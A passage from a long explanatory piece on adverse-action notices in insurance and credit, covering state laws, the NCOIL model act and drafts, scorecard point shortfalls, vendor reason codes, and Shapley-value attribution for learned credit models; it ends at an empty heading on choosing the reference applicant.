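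- Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan do not let insurers set auto prices by credit. Maryland bans the use of credit for homeowners insurance and allows it for auto insurance only in pricing a new policy.
- Idaho limits the effect on the price. With everything else equal, the customer with the worst credit may pay at most twice as much as the one with the best.

About ten states, including California, Georgia, Illinois and Virginia, also have an older, more general kind of law. According to the chart, these laws require specific reasons for adverse underwriting decisions in all lines of insurance, whether or not credit was involved. They should help someone an insurer refuses because of past claims, but may do less for someone it accepts at a high price, since underwriting usually means choosing whom to cover.

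### The argument over the model act

The Center for Economic Justice thought the model act protected almost nobody. It complained that insurers' trade associations had negotiated the text with one or two groups of insurance agents. The committee vote was 20 to 5, and the Center said at least seven of those 25 legislators worked in the industry. In Insurance Journal's *Model Credit Bill Scores Big* (2003), Lynn Knauf of the Alliance of American Insurers openly called the bill a consensus effort with "every compromise the industry could throw in there".

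The group's criticism of the act's notices is more concrete. It called the standard reason codes "meaningless to consumers" and asked readers to compare a driver told that the price rose because of two at-fault claims with one told that it rose because of too many retail accounts. The first driver knows which events counted and can check them, but the second doesn't know which accounts the insurer means, how many would have been acceptable, or whether closing one would help.

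The group wanted insurers to list the four most important factors in order, with the customer's own value for each and the best possible value. A hypothetical entry is "retail accounts: you have 7; best is 2 or fewer". The group also wanted insurers to disclose the score and every factor in it. The credit bureau TransUnion had already rewritten its codes to include the best value for each factor, so at least part of the proposal was evidently workable.

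The group also attacked the rule that an insurer may not refuse a customer or set a renewal price based on credit alone. It argued that the rule changed nothing because every insurer already considered other factors. This seems right about prices. An insurer that checks a customer's driving record, finds it clean and then charges more because of credit has still considered another factor.

Insurers defend the scores more than the notices. According to the NAIC, they argue that the scores let them measure risk more accurately, and that without them low-risk customers would pay more to cover the losses of others. If true, this is a good reason to use credit in pricing, but it doesn't affect how clearly an insurer should explain a price. The best argument for secrecy is that the scoring models are trade secrets, and the model act protects them as such. The Center for Economic Justice replied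 that several states made the models public and that insurers kept using them there.

### What a credit-only notice leaves out

Insurers commonly set a price by starting from a base amount and multiplying it by a factor for each characteristic. Suppose the base is $1,000, and a customer's credit multiplies it by 1.30, the territory where she lives by 1.20 and her vehicle by 1.10:

$$1{,}000 \times 1.30 \times 1.20 \times 1.10 = 1{,}716$$

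She pays $716 more than the base whatever order the insurer multiplies the factors in, but how much of that comes from credit depends on the order. If the insurer applies credit first, the price rises from $1,000 to $1,300, so credit adds $300. If it applies credit last, the price rises from $1,320 to $1,716, so credit adds $396.

| Factor | Adds if applied first | Adds if applied last |
|---|---|---|
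| Credit (× 1.30) | $300 | $396 |
| Territory (× 1.20) | $200 | $286 |
| Vehicle (× 1.10) | $100 | $156 |
| Total | $600 | $838 |

Neither column adds up to $716. The first leaves out the extra cost of the factors multiplying one another, and the second counts some of it more than once. The ranking here is the same whatever order the factors are applied in, with credit adding the most and the vehicle the least. An insurer could therefore truthfully list the three factors by importance, but to state a dollar amount for each, it would have to choose a rule for dividing up the shared part. The same problem is harder to solve with learned models.

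In *Safeco*, the Supreme Court in effect made that choice for credit. If the insurer uses a factor of 1.00 when it ignores credit, the price is $1,320, so the legally relevant difference is $396. That is also the more useful figure for the customer, because it is what she would save if her credit factor fell to 1.00 and nothing else changed.

Under the model act she would receive up to four reasons, all of which could come from her credit file, such as a late payment, a high card balance, a new account and too many retail accounts. The notice need not mention her territory or vehicle, which would cost her $320 over the base even with neutral credit. She could easily conclude that her credit alone explains her high premium.

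The omission is more serious at renewal. Suppose the insurer raises her territory factor from 1.20 to 1.50 and leaves the others alone, so her premium rises by 25 percent, to $2,145. Because her credit has not changed, a law about credit notices will probably not require the insurer to explain anything. This is not certain, because her credit factor also multiplies the new territory factor. She pays $429 more, but with neutral credit the increase would have been $330. Credit was therefore a "necessary condition" of the size of the increase but not of the fact that the price went up, and the insurer's duty to explain may depend on which of these counts.

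### The 2022 transparency drafts

NCOIL considered a broader law. The October draft of its *Insurance Underwriting Transparency Model Act* (2022) covered external consumer data (outside information that insurers use to supplement their traditional sources), such as a person's social media footprint, purchasing habits and internet activities. It excluded motor vehicle records, claims histories, the physical condition of the property, and driving data that customers supply themselves. A rejected applicant could ask in writing for the factors from the external data, up to a limit of ten. An existing customer would receive them after an adverse action without having to ask.

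The sponsor replaced this text in November. The new version in NCOIL's files would require an insurer to explain a decision whatever information it had used, not only when it had used outside data. It covered refusals, cancellations, nonrenewals and premium increases of more than 9.99 percent for auto and homeowners insurance. The insurer would disclose the principal factors, again up to ten, in the first notice or on request. Citing internal standards, models or a failure to reach a particular score would not be enough, which is close to the wording of Regulation B.

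The draft would have helped the customer whose territory factor rose. Her 25 percent increase was well over the threshold, so the insurer would have had to name the territory. But the draft excluded increases in an insurer's statewide base rate. If the insurer had left her factors alone and raised the base from $1,000 to $1,250, she would have paid the same $2,145, and the insurer would not have had to explain why. The draft would also have done little for new customers, and was narrower than *Safeco* in this respect, because it measured increases against the expiring premium, which a new customer does not have.

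Both versions let the insurer list the factors "in no particular order". That would matter little if the list were limited to four factors, but in a list of ten, a factor that added $400 could come after one that added $6, and the customer would not know which to look into first. The November version also left enforcement entirely to the state insurance commissioner and gave customers no right to sue.

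NCOIL's property and casualty committee was due to consider the substitute on November 18, 2022. The drafts predate that meeting and record no vote. The credit act of 2002, which NCOIL renewed in 2025 and many states have written into law, still covers only credit information.

### Explaining the whole price

Some states require insurers to disclose other parts of the price. The NAIC's chart shows that Maryland auto insurers must give policyholders a statement on rating factors. If they use credit scores, they must also explain how these may increase the premium. Nebraska auto insurers must state the location they used to set the price and whether credit affected it. These disclosures are simple, but the customer in the multiplication example would at least learn from the Nebraska one that her territory affected her price.

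Washington already required insurers to state the amount of a higher renewal premium at least 20 days before the old policy expired. Under a rule its insurance commissioner adopted in 2024, auto and homeowners customers can also ask in writing why a premium rose. The explanation can cover any factor behind the increase, such as location or claims, and does not depend on a credit report.

The disclosures required for wildfire scores are closer to what the Center for Economic Justice wanted for credit. These scores estimate the fire risk of a particular house, and a high one can make a policy expensive or impossible to get. Rules California adopted in 2022 require insurers that use these scores to give homeowners their score, explain it, identify work on the property that could lower it, and allow an appeal. Colorado's legislature passed a similar law in 2025. These explanations can be easier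 to check and act on than most reasons on a credit notice. For example, a homeowner who learns that shrubs near the wall raised the score can remove them, or contest the score if there are no shrubs.

Regulators' guidance on AI has so far added little about the reasons insurers must give. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that calls for insurers to have a written program for governing their AI systems, including procedures for telling consumers that they use AI and giving them appropriate information. The bulletin states that existing insurance law applies to decisions that AI makes or supports, but it sets no format for reasons and no minimum number. An NAIC working group is now developing a framework for overseeing the data and models that insurers buy from outside vendors. The framework could affect notices, because under the model act the same vendors supply the standard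 explanations that insurers may copy.

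## How reasons are computed from a points scorecard

Before a lender or vendor can give reasons for a low score, someone has to turn the score into a ranked list of causes. On a scorecard, that means finding the characteristics on which the applicant's points fell furthest below a baseline. The meaning of a shortfall depends on how the points were derived.

### From loan records to weights of evidence

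A developer starts with records of past borrowers and labels each borrower good or bad, depending on whether they defaulted. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) builds two scorecards this way from a public file of 150,000 borrowers, treating anyone who fell more than 90 days behind as having defaulted.

The developer then divides each characteristic into classes, such as bands of monthly income. By convention, each class holds at least 5 percent of borrowers, and risk rises or falls steadily from one class to the next. Because of this steady direction, an applicant whose notice gives only "income" as a reason can guess that it was too low and usually be right.

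Each class gets a weight of evidence, which compares how common the class is among good borrowers with how common it is among bad ones. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the standard definition, where ln is the natural logarithm:

$$\text{WoE} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of all good borrowers who fall in the class}}{\text{share of all bad borrowers who fall in the class}}\right)$$

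A weight of zero means the class is exactly as risky as the whole population, and a positive weight means it is safer. Some authors invert the fraction, so that positive means riskier. In Poretschkin's data, 13.7 percent of the good borrowers had a monthly income of 9,900 or more, compared with 8.7 percent of the bad ones, so the weight for that class is ln(13.7/8.7), or about 0.45. The class with monthly incomes from 2,692 to 4,000 held 13.3 percent of the good borrowers and 18.6 percent of the bad ones, which gives a weight of −0.34.

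Borrowers with no income on file had a weight of evidence of 0.21, better than the weight for anyone who reported an income of 7,059 or less. A weight of evidence reflects earlier borrowers' outcomes, even if no one can explain them.

### From weights to points

The weight for one characteristic does not depend on the others. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of utilization, the share of a person's available credit that they have used. Utilization of 85 percent gets the same weight in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent late payments.

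The developer next fits a logistic regression, which considers the characteristics together and gives each one a coefficient, β. It predicts the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default:

$$\text{log odds} = a - \beta_1\,\text{WoE}_1 - \beta_2\,\text{WoE}_2 - \dots - \beta_n\,\text{WoE}_n$$

The constant *a* is the same for everyone. The minus signs are there because a positive weight means less risk.

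Finally, the developer converts log odds to points by choosing what some round score should mean and how many points should double the odds of repayment. The documentation for Toad, a software package for building scorecards, uses a scale on which 600 points means 50 good borrowers for every bad one, and each extra 20 points doubles that ratio. The conversion is:

$$\text{factor} = \frac{20}{\ln 2} \approx 28.85 \qquad \text{offset} = 600 - 28.85 \times \ln 50 \approx 487.1$$

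$$\text{score} = \text{offset} - \text{factor} \times \text{log odds}$$

A class is therefore worth factor × β × WoE points, plus a constant that every applicant receives. The scale is arbitrary. SAS's *Create a Scorecard with a Logistic Regression Model*, a manual for widely used statistical software, sets 600 points at odds of 30 to 1. Changing the scale stretches or shifts all the points alike, so it can't change which shortfall is largest, except through rounding.

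The coefficients matter more. A scorecard with only one characteristic would have a coefficient of 1, but with several characteristics the coefficients are usually smaller because the characteristics overlap. In Poretschkin's data, two or more payments 30 to 59 days late had a weight of −1.895, which would deduct 55 points with a coefficient of 1. The automated scorecard deducts 28, which implies a coefficient of about 0.51. Other characteristics, such as the counts of longer delays, account for much of the 27-point difference.

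The developer's judgement also affects the points. An algorithm chose the characteristics and class boundaries for one scorecard, and a person chose them for the other. The two scorecards were almost equally good at telling defaulters from other borrowers, but an applicant with a monthly income of 3,100 gets −5 points for income on the automated scorecard and −2 on the manual one. Income could therefore be a reason for refusal on one and not on the other.

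### The two official methods

The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B suggests two methods. In both, the lender calculates how far the applicant's points for each factor fell below a group average. The group is either applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or all applicants. The lender can calculate the averages while developing the scorecard or while using it.

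In an invented case, a scorecard has five factors and a cut-off of 200. The applicant scores 150, and the lender refuses her.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 15 | 70 | 30 |
| Utilization | 25 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Inquiries | 20 | 32 | 12 | 34 | 14 |
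| Installment debt | 35 | 38 | 3 | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 205 | 55 | 244 | 94 |

Suppose the lender gives the applicant three reasons. If it compares her with applicants near the cut-off, her notice lists utilization, payment history and inquiries. If it compares her with all applicants, the notice lists payment history, utilization and the age of her oldest account. Both notices are lawful, although they are based on the same record and scorecard. If the lender gives four reasons, both methods list the same factors in a different order.

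The age of her oldest account is a reason when she is compared with all applicants, but not when she is compared with those who barely passed. She got 30 points for it. Applicants who barely passed also tended to have young accounts and averaged 35 points, so account age does little to explain why they passed and she did not. The average across all applicants is 50 points, 20 more than she got.

Comparing her with people near the cut-off seems to better explain why the lender refused her. Comparing her with all applicants explains why she scored lower than most of them, which depends on who applies. If the lender started advertising to recent graduates, the average for account age would fall, and that reason could drop off her notice. At a lender with mostly weak applicants, the overall average might be 145, and she would be above average but still refused. But the interpretation does not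 define "slightly above" the cut-off, and the group within a few points of it may be too small to give stable averages.

### Why the shortfalls add up

The shortfalls in each comparison sum exactly to the difference between the applicant's total and the group's average total. If *s* is her points on a factor and *s̄* is the group's average on it, then:

$$\text{average total} - \text{her total} = (\bar{s}_1 - s_1) + (\bar{s}_2 - s_2) + \dots + (\bar{s}_n - s_n)$$

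This works because the total is a sum, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The near-cut-off shortfalls add up to 55, rather than the 50 points she needed, because that group averaged 205, 5 points above the cut-off.

Addition also makes each shortfall independent of the others. If she raised her utilization points from 25 to 45, her total would rise by 20 whatever her payment history. In the insurance example, the amount that credit added depended on the order in which the insurer multiplied its factors. A scorecard avoids this problem because it works in log odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

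The shortfalls are therefore exact in points, but the same number of points can change the probability of default by different amounts for different applicants. On Toad's scale, 20 more points halve the odds of default. That could lower a risky applicant's probability of default from about 17 percent to 9 percent, and a safe applicant's from 2 percent to 1 percent.

A list of shortfalls also leaves out strengths. If the applicant had 45 points for installment debt, 7 above the near-cut-off average, her total would be 160 and the gap would be 45. Her shortfalls on the other four factors would still add up to 52. The notice would list those shortfalls but not the 7 points that partly offset them.

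### What the arithmetic does not settle

The subtraction uses the points as given, but when characteristics overlap, the number of points each one has is somewhat arbitrary. If two characteristics recorded the same late payment, the developer could drop either without losing any information, or split the points between them in almost any proportion. Developers check for overlap, but the usual test is lenient. Poretschkin's automated process removed a characteristic only when the others explained more than 90 percent of its variation.

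The scorecard in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect on the ranking. It has sixteen characteristics and was built from the records of people who had applied for home equity credit. It scores the average age of a person's accounts and the age of the oldest account separately. Someone with a short history can get −13 points for the average age and −9 for the oldest account, and heavy utilization subtracts another 13. The average person in the data gets about zero for each of the three.

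If the lender ranks the characteristics one by one, utilization ties for first. If it treats the two ages as a factor group (several related inputs that count as one candidate reason), account age comes first with a shortfall of 22 points. The interpretation does not specify whether lenders should group related factors. Ranking one subject as two separate characteristics can push it down the list, as here, or let it take up two of the four reason lines.

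Some methods also use comparisons other than the two official ones. Bücker and colleagues compare a person's points with the average of the sample they used to build the scorecard, which is close to the official comparison with all applicants. But according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), it is common to compare the refused person with a reference applicant who has the best or nearly the best value for every characteristic.

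Suppose the maximum points for the five factors in the invented case are 75, 70, 80, 40 and 45, in the table's order. The applicant then falls short by 35, 45, 50, 20 and 10. The age of her oldest account, which ranked fourth in the comparison with people near the cut-off, now ranks first. Measuring from the maximum favors factors with a wide range of points, even if almost nobody gets the top score on them.

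The interpretation gives no test for whether such a list is "substantially similar" to the result of an official method. A lender could argue that this list qualifies because its three largest items are the same as in the comparison with all applicants, though in reverse order. For another applicant, the two lists might share only one of their three largest items.

Even among people who passed, the choice of comparison group can change the leading reason. In a simulation with a learned model, Sudjianto and Burakov compared refused applicants first with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with the narrow passers whose records were most similar to theirs. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of the refused applicants.

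The lender also has to decide how many reasons to list. In the invented case, using the near-cut-off averages, a list of four includes account age, where the applicant lost 5 points, and leaves out installment debt, where she lost 3. Rounding alone can create or remove a difference that small. In Poretschkin's automated scorecard, two neighboring income classes with different weights both round to −3 points. The interpretation has no rule for ties. The list also doesn't have to show the points lost, so utilization, at 20 points, and account age each get one line. Four reasons cover 52 of her 55 missing points because there are only five factors. On a scorecard with sixteen, they could easily cover less than half of the gap.

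### How lenders get the codes

A lender with its own scorecard usually uses software to compute the reasons. SAS's program, for example, can record up to five characteristics that lowered each applicant's score the most. In one SAS example, the purpose of the loan lowered an applicant's score by 14 points. The user chooses whether to measure these reductions against a weighted average or a "neutral score", which is typically the points that a class with a weight of evidence of zero would get.

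Software can get even this simple step wrong. SAS's *Problem Note 51072*, from 2013, warned that the company's program might include characteristics that had not lowered the score enough to count, or omit ones that had, without giving an error message. SAS released a fix and told users how to check their results by hand, which they could do only because they had the points to compare.

When a lender buys a score from a credit bureau, the bureau runs the scoring company's model on the person's file and returns the score with four or five reason codes. The lender looks up the phrase for each code and prints it. BankersOnline's *Selecting Reasons For Adverse Action*, a 2003 compliance guide, told lenders to be sure to buy the reasons along with the score.

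VantageScore, a competitor of FICO, ranks its codes by how many points the person lost on each item compared with a perfect score. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* explains that even people with excellent scores get codes, generally for characteristics where they fell just short of the maximum. This approach suits the key factors that the FCRA requires to be disclosed, but a lender that also uses the codes as its principal reasons under the ECOA relies on the vendor's ranking being close enough to one of the official methods.

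The meaning of a code number depends on the credit bureau and the scoring system. In FICO's (2025) list for its scores, code 03 from Equifax or Experian means that the person has too few bank-issued or national revolving accounts, such as credit cards. From TransUnion, the same code means that loan balances are too high compared with the original loan amounts. Code 13 means a recent late payment in FICO's system and a recently opened account in VantageScore's. A lender that changes bureaus without updating its table of phrases would send false reasons, and neither the lender nor the applicant would easily notice.

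One event can also use up several codes. A missed payment may produce one code for how recent it was, another for how serious it was and a third for the number of accounts with late payments. These codes overlap, like the account ages in Bücker's scorecard. FICO ensures that no code appears twice for one file, but three different codes can still refer to the same missed payment.

The bureau sometimes returns fewer than four reason codes. If a person has no accounts, or none with recent activity, the bureau sends an exclusion code instead of a score. A lender that refuses the person for that reason has to write its own explanation.

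Lenders also remain responsible for the wording of the reasons. FICO (2013) wrote that it had considered the concerns of the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator when drafting its phrases, and thought regulators would probably accept them. The current list still advises lenders to have legal and compliance staff review the phrases and change them where necessary.

Vendor codes are hardest to use when a bureau's score is only one factor in the lender's own scorecard. Bücker and colleagues' scorecard includes such an outside risk estimate, worth between −11 and 14 points. If an applicant falls furthest short on this estimate, subtraction gives the lender a reason that amounts to "low score", which is hardly more specific than saying the applicant missed the cut-off. The lender could instead use the codes behind the outside score, but the vendor ranked them on a different scale and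 against a different standard, so the lender cannot merge them exactly with its own list.

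## How reasons are computed from a learned model

In a learned model, the effect of one input can depend on the values of others, which statisticians call an interaction. A lender therefore cannot find the reasons for a refusal by subtracting points. When two factors together produce an effect that neither produces alone, the lender has to decide how much of that effect to attribute to each.

### Dividing a joint effect

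Suppose a model predicts the log odds of default, so a higher number means more risk. A lender compares a refused applicant with an approved one who has low credit utilization and no late payments. High utilization alone would add 1.0 to the approved applicant's log odds, and late payments alone would add 0.5. The refused applicant has both, and her log odds are 2.5 higher. The separate effects account for 1.5 of that, and the other 1.0 comes from the combination, perhaps because late payments are a worse sign in someone who has nearly used up their credit.

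If the lender starts from the approved applicant's record and changes utilization first, the log odds rise by 1.0. If it changes delinquency first, then changing utilization raises them by 2.0, from 0.5 to 2.5. Both figures are correct, so utilization has no single point value in the model. The insurer that multiplied its pricing factors had the same difficulty.

Nair and colleagues, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from the two-factor case and average over the two orders:

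| Order of changes | Utilization adds | Delinquency adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization first | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Delinquency first | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Each factor's share is its separate effect plus half of the joint effect. In a model without interactions, both orders would give the same figures, and the method would reduce to the subtraction that lenders do on a scorecard.

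### The Shapley value

The averages in the last row are Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is its share of a score difference, found by averaging its effect over every order in which the inputs could be changed. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average rise in profit when that person joins the colleagues already there.

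For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that already have the applicant's values, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v(S)* is the model's log odds at that point. The term in square brackets is the amount that input *i* adds when it changes next. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, utilization comes first in half of the orders and last in half, so its share is ½ × 1.0 + ½ × 2.0 = 1.5. With three inputs, each input comes first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and second in a third. The orders in which it comes second are split equally by which of the other two inputs comes first, so each of those cases has a weight of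 one sixth.

The shares add up to the whole difference. Two inputs with identical roles get equal shares, and an input that never changes *v* gets a share of zero. If a model's output is the sum of many trees, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the individual trees. Shapley's rule is the only rule with all these properties, which its supporters often cite as the reason to use it.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that Shapley values are unique only once *v*, the function that assigns a payoff to each subset of inputs, is fixed. A credit model needs some value for utilization before it can produce a score, so the analyst has to choose what to put in place of an absent input. Different choices define different functions *v* and so give the inputs different Shapley values.

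### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, fill in absent inputs from a reference applicant, the real or constructed applicant with whom the lender compares the refused person. The procedure they proposed in 2022 has five steps:

1. Put closely related inputs, such as all measures of late payment, into factor groups.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
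3. Start from the reference applicant's record and replace one group at a time with the refused applicant's values, noting how much the log odds change. Repeat this for every possible order of the groups.
4. Average each group's changes over all the orders.
5. Name the groups with the largest averages as the reasons.

Sundararajan and Najmi had named this version of the calculation "baseline Shapley." It runs the model once for every combination of groups and needs no statistical approximation. Six groups require 64 runs and twenty require about a million, which Nair and colleagues still consider practical. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure.

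The bank's researchers tried the method on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers with ten inputs. They constrained their neural network so that late payments and inquiries could only raise the predicted risk and a longer credit history could only lower it. They refused anyone with a predicted default probability above 25 percent. The reference applicant was a constructed person at the 75th percentile of every input, with a default probability of 1.6 percent.

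One refused applicant had a default probability of 29.4 percent, and the gap in log odds was 3.24. Credit age accounted for 1.93 of that gap, inquiries for 1.17, balances for 0.13 and utilization for 0.02. A notice that cited only credit age and inquiries would cover about 96 percent of the gap. A lender that always listed four reasons would also cite utilization, which accounted for about half of one percent.

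The constraint on direction makes these reasons easier to understand. An applicant who sees "number of inquiries" can safely assume there were too many. Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should have such constraints where experts know which way a factor ought to work. They also want predictions to change smoothly. The prediction of a tree-based model jumps at each split, so two applicants with almost identical records can get clearly different predictions. The jumps may be small in an ensemble, but the researchers still think they are hard to justify to a refused applicant. For the same reason, they criticize scorecards that divide income or utilization into bands.

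One common shortcut is to fit a simple linear model to the learned model's behavior near the denied applicant. It is unreliable when the approved applicant used for comparison is far from the denied one, because the simple model no longer fits there.

### Why a group is more than the sum of its inputs

Software often reports a Shapley value for each separate input. It would be convenient if a lender could add up the values within a group, but the total can differ from the value the group gets when its inputs change together. The second refused applicant in the Wells Fargo example had a default probability of 85.8 percent and several overdue accounts:

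| Factor group | Sum of separate shares | Share as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments (three inputs) | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Credit age (one input) | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Balances (two inputs) | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Utilization (two inputs) | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Inquiries (two inputs) | 0 | 0 |

Apart from rounding, both columns add up to the gap of 5.91. The grouping added 0.22 to credit age, even though credit age was a single input in both calculations.

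The discrepancy comes from effects that involve three or more inputs. Suppose a model adds 3.0 to the log odds only if an applicant has overdue accounts, a large amount past due and a short credit history. Treated separately, the three inputs get 1.0 each, so the two measures of late payment get 2.0 between them. If the lender combines those two into one group, the 3.0 is split equally between the group and the short credit history, so the group gets 1.5. Interactions between just two inputs don't change a group's total.

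Grouping the inputs changes this applicant's notice a lot, even though the totals differ only slightly. When the inputs are ranked separately, her top four are the number of accounts 30 days late, the amount past due, credit age and the number of accounts 60 days late, so three of the four reasons would describe late payments. After grouping, only late payments and credit age raise her risk relative to the reference applicant, so the notice would have two reasons.

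Groups also prevent some impossible records. Suppose the refused applicant owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit and the reference applicant owes $2,000 on a $20,000 limit. If the lender gives the reference applicant the refused applicant's utilization and changes nothing else, the model scores someone who owes $2,000 on a $20,000 limit but uses 90 percent of it. That combination is impossible, so the model has learned nothing about it. Changing balance, limit and utilization together avoids the contradiction. But the lender can still create unlikely combinations across groups, such as a two-year credit history with a very high limit, and the model's scores for these may be unreliable.

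Even with sensible groups, dividing a joint effect can keep an important factor off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally between credit history and utilization, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilization figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

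An alternative is to rank each factor by how much the log odds would fall if only that factor changed, but this can fail too. Suppose the model adds a penalty if an applicant has either of two problems, and she has both. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of it to either problem. Shapley values attribute half to each. They seem a reasonable compromise when the aim is to account for the whole gap, but neither the statute nor Regulation B specifies how to divide a joint effect.

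### What other methods put in place of an absent input

Most software that computes Shapley values compares the applicant with a group of borrowers rather than a single reference applicant. The two methods can be compared using 100 invented borrowers and the model in which high utilization alone adds 1.0 to the log odds, delinquency alone adds 0.5, and both together add 2.5. Fifty of the borrowers have neither problem, 10 have only high utilization, 10 have only delinquency, and 30 have both. The average log odds for all 100 are 0.9 above those of a borrower with neither problem. The applicant again has both problems.

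| What replaces an absent input | Utilization | Delinquency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of one reference applicant with neither problem | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Values from all 100 borrowers | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.60 |
| Values from borrowers who match the applicant on the inputs present | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.60 |
| Branch averages in a tree that asks about utilization first | 1.21 | 0.39 | 1.60 |
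| Branch averages in a tree that asks about delinquency first | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

In the second row, the analyst fills in an absent input with the values of many people in turn and averages the results. Chen and colleagues show that this equals calculating baseline Shapley against each of those people and averaging the shares. The people in the sample are therefore still a reference group. A lender can use all its applicants, which is roughly the second comparison that Regulation B's interpretation suggests for scorecards, or it can limit the sample to people who narrowly passed.

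The method in the third row takes replacement values only from people who resemble the applicant. If her high utilization is treated as known, the replacement value for delinquency comes from other borrowers with high utilization, most of whom have been late. This produces more realistic records, but *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025), a paper on Shapley methods, notes that an input with no influence on the model can still get a share because it is correlated with an input that has influence. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated this with a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs. The method gave shares to the other seven as well.

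This is a serious fault in a credit notice, because the lender is allowed to cite only factors it considered or scored. The same behavior can help an auditor, because shares that spread across correlated inputs may show that a model relies on a protected characteristic through other data, as Chen and colleagues point out. A lender could sensibly use this method to look for proxies and a different one to write its notices.

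The method also needs data on many people similar to the applicant. If no one else in the data exactly shares any of her values, fixing any one input leaves only her own record. The first input fixed therefore gets the entire difference, and averaging over all orders gives every input an equal share, regardless of how the model uses them. Analysts can accept approximate matches instead, but they must then decide how close a match has to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found that the shares changed with that decision.

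The last two rows come from a shortcut in TreeSHAP, a popular program for models made of decision trees. When a tree splits on an absent input, the program follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training records went each way, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes. Suppose the only known input is that the applicant has been delinquent. If a tree splits on utilization first, the program weights the two branches at 40 and 60 percent and gets 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3. If a tree splits on delinquency first, the program takes the delinquent branch, where 30 of the 40 borrowers also have high utilization, and gets 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.0.

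The two trees make identical predictions for everyone, but one gives utilization as the leading reason and the other gives delinquency. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves that an input can even appear to raise the score in one tree and lower it in an equivalent one. It's hard to see how a reason can accurately describe a decision if it depends on the order of questions in a tree, which has no effect on the decision.

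TreeSHAP has a second version without this defect. It uses a sample of background records, as in the second row of the table, and its results depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), this version is now the default, and the program's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background records. Larger samples make it slow. To reproduce a lender's reasons, one therefore needs to know which version of TreeSHAP and which background records the lender used.

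Integrated gradients is the best-known gradient-based method. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's. At each point it measures how steeply the output rises with each input, then adds up the results for that input. No input is ever left out, and the model scores hypothetical applicants partway between the two. The method needs a model whose output changes smoothly, such as a neural network. It does not apply to boosted trees, because a tree's output is flat between jumps.

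Integrated gradients also gives 1.5 and 1.0 on a smooth version of the two-factor example, in which the joint effect is proportional to utilization times delinquency. The methods can disagree on other functions. If the output is the cube of the sum of two inputs, and these rise from zero to 5 and 1, integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, while baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that each method is the only one that satisfies a certain list of conditions, and the two lists differ in one item. Under baseline Shapley, if raising an input never lowers the model's output, a higher value of that input never gets a smaller share. This is useful in credit, where late payments should not count for less when an applicant has more of them.

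Baseline Shapley seems the best fit for a refusal notice, because it compares the applicant with people who passed and ignores inputs the model doesn't use. Lenders still have to check how it behaves on their own models. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) lists checking whether a particular technique is reliable in a particular context as one way lenders can adapt their disclosures.

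### Choosing the reference applicant

Nair and colleagues do not prescribe a reference applicant. They suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable than the common choice of the best or nearly the best values. Another option is the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which also provides a counterfactual explanation. However, this reference differs from one applicant to the next, which the lender may find hard to explain.

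Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the cut-off. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant, and it should show the applicant where they fell short of qualifying. The constructed applicant in the Wells Fargo example had a default probability of 1.6 percent, far lower than the 25 percent limit required.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches the applicant on anything she can't change, such as her age. Those inputs then get no share of the difference in score, so the explanation covers only what she can act on. This would suit advice on improving an application, but it conflicts with the ban on omitting a principal reason, even one that only time can change, such as a short credit history.

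### How much the reference matters

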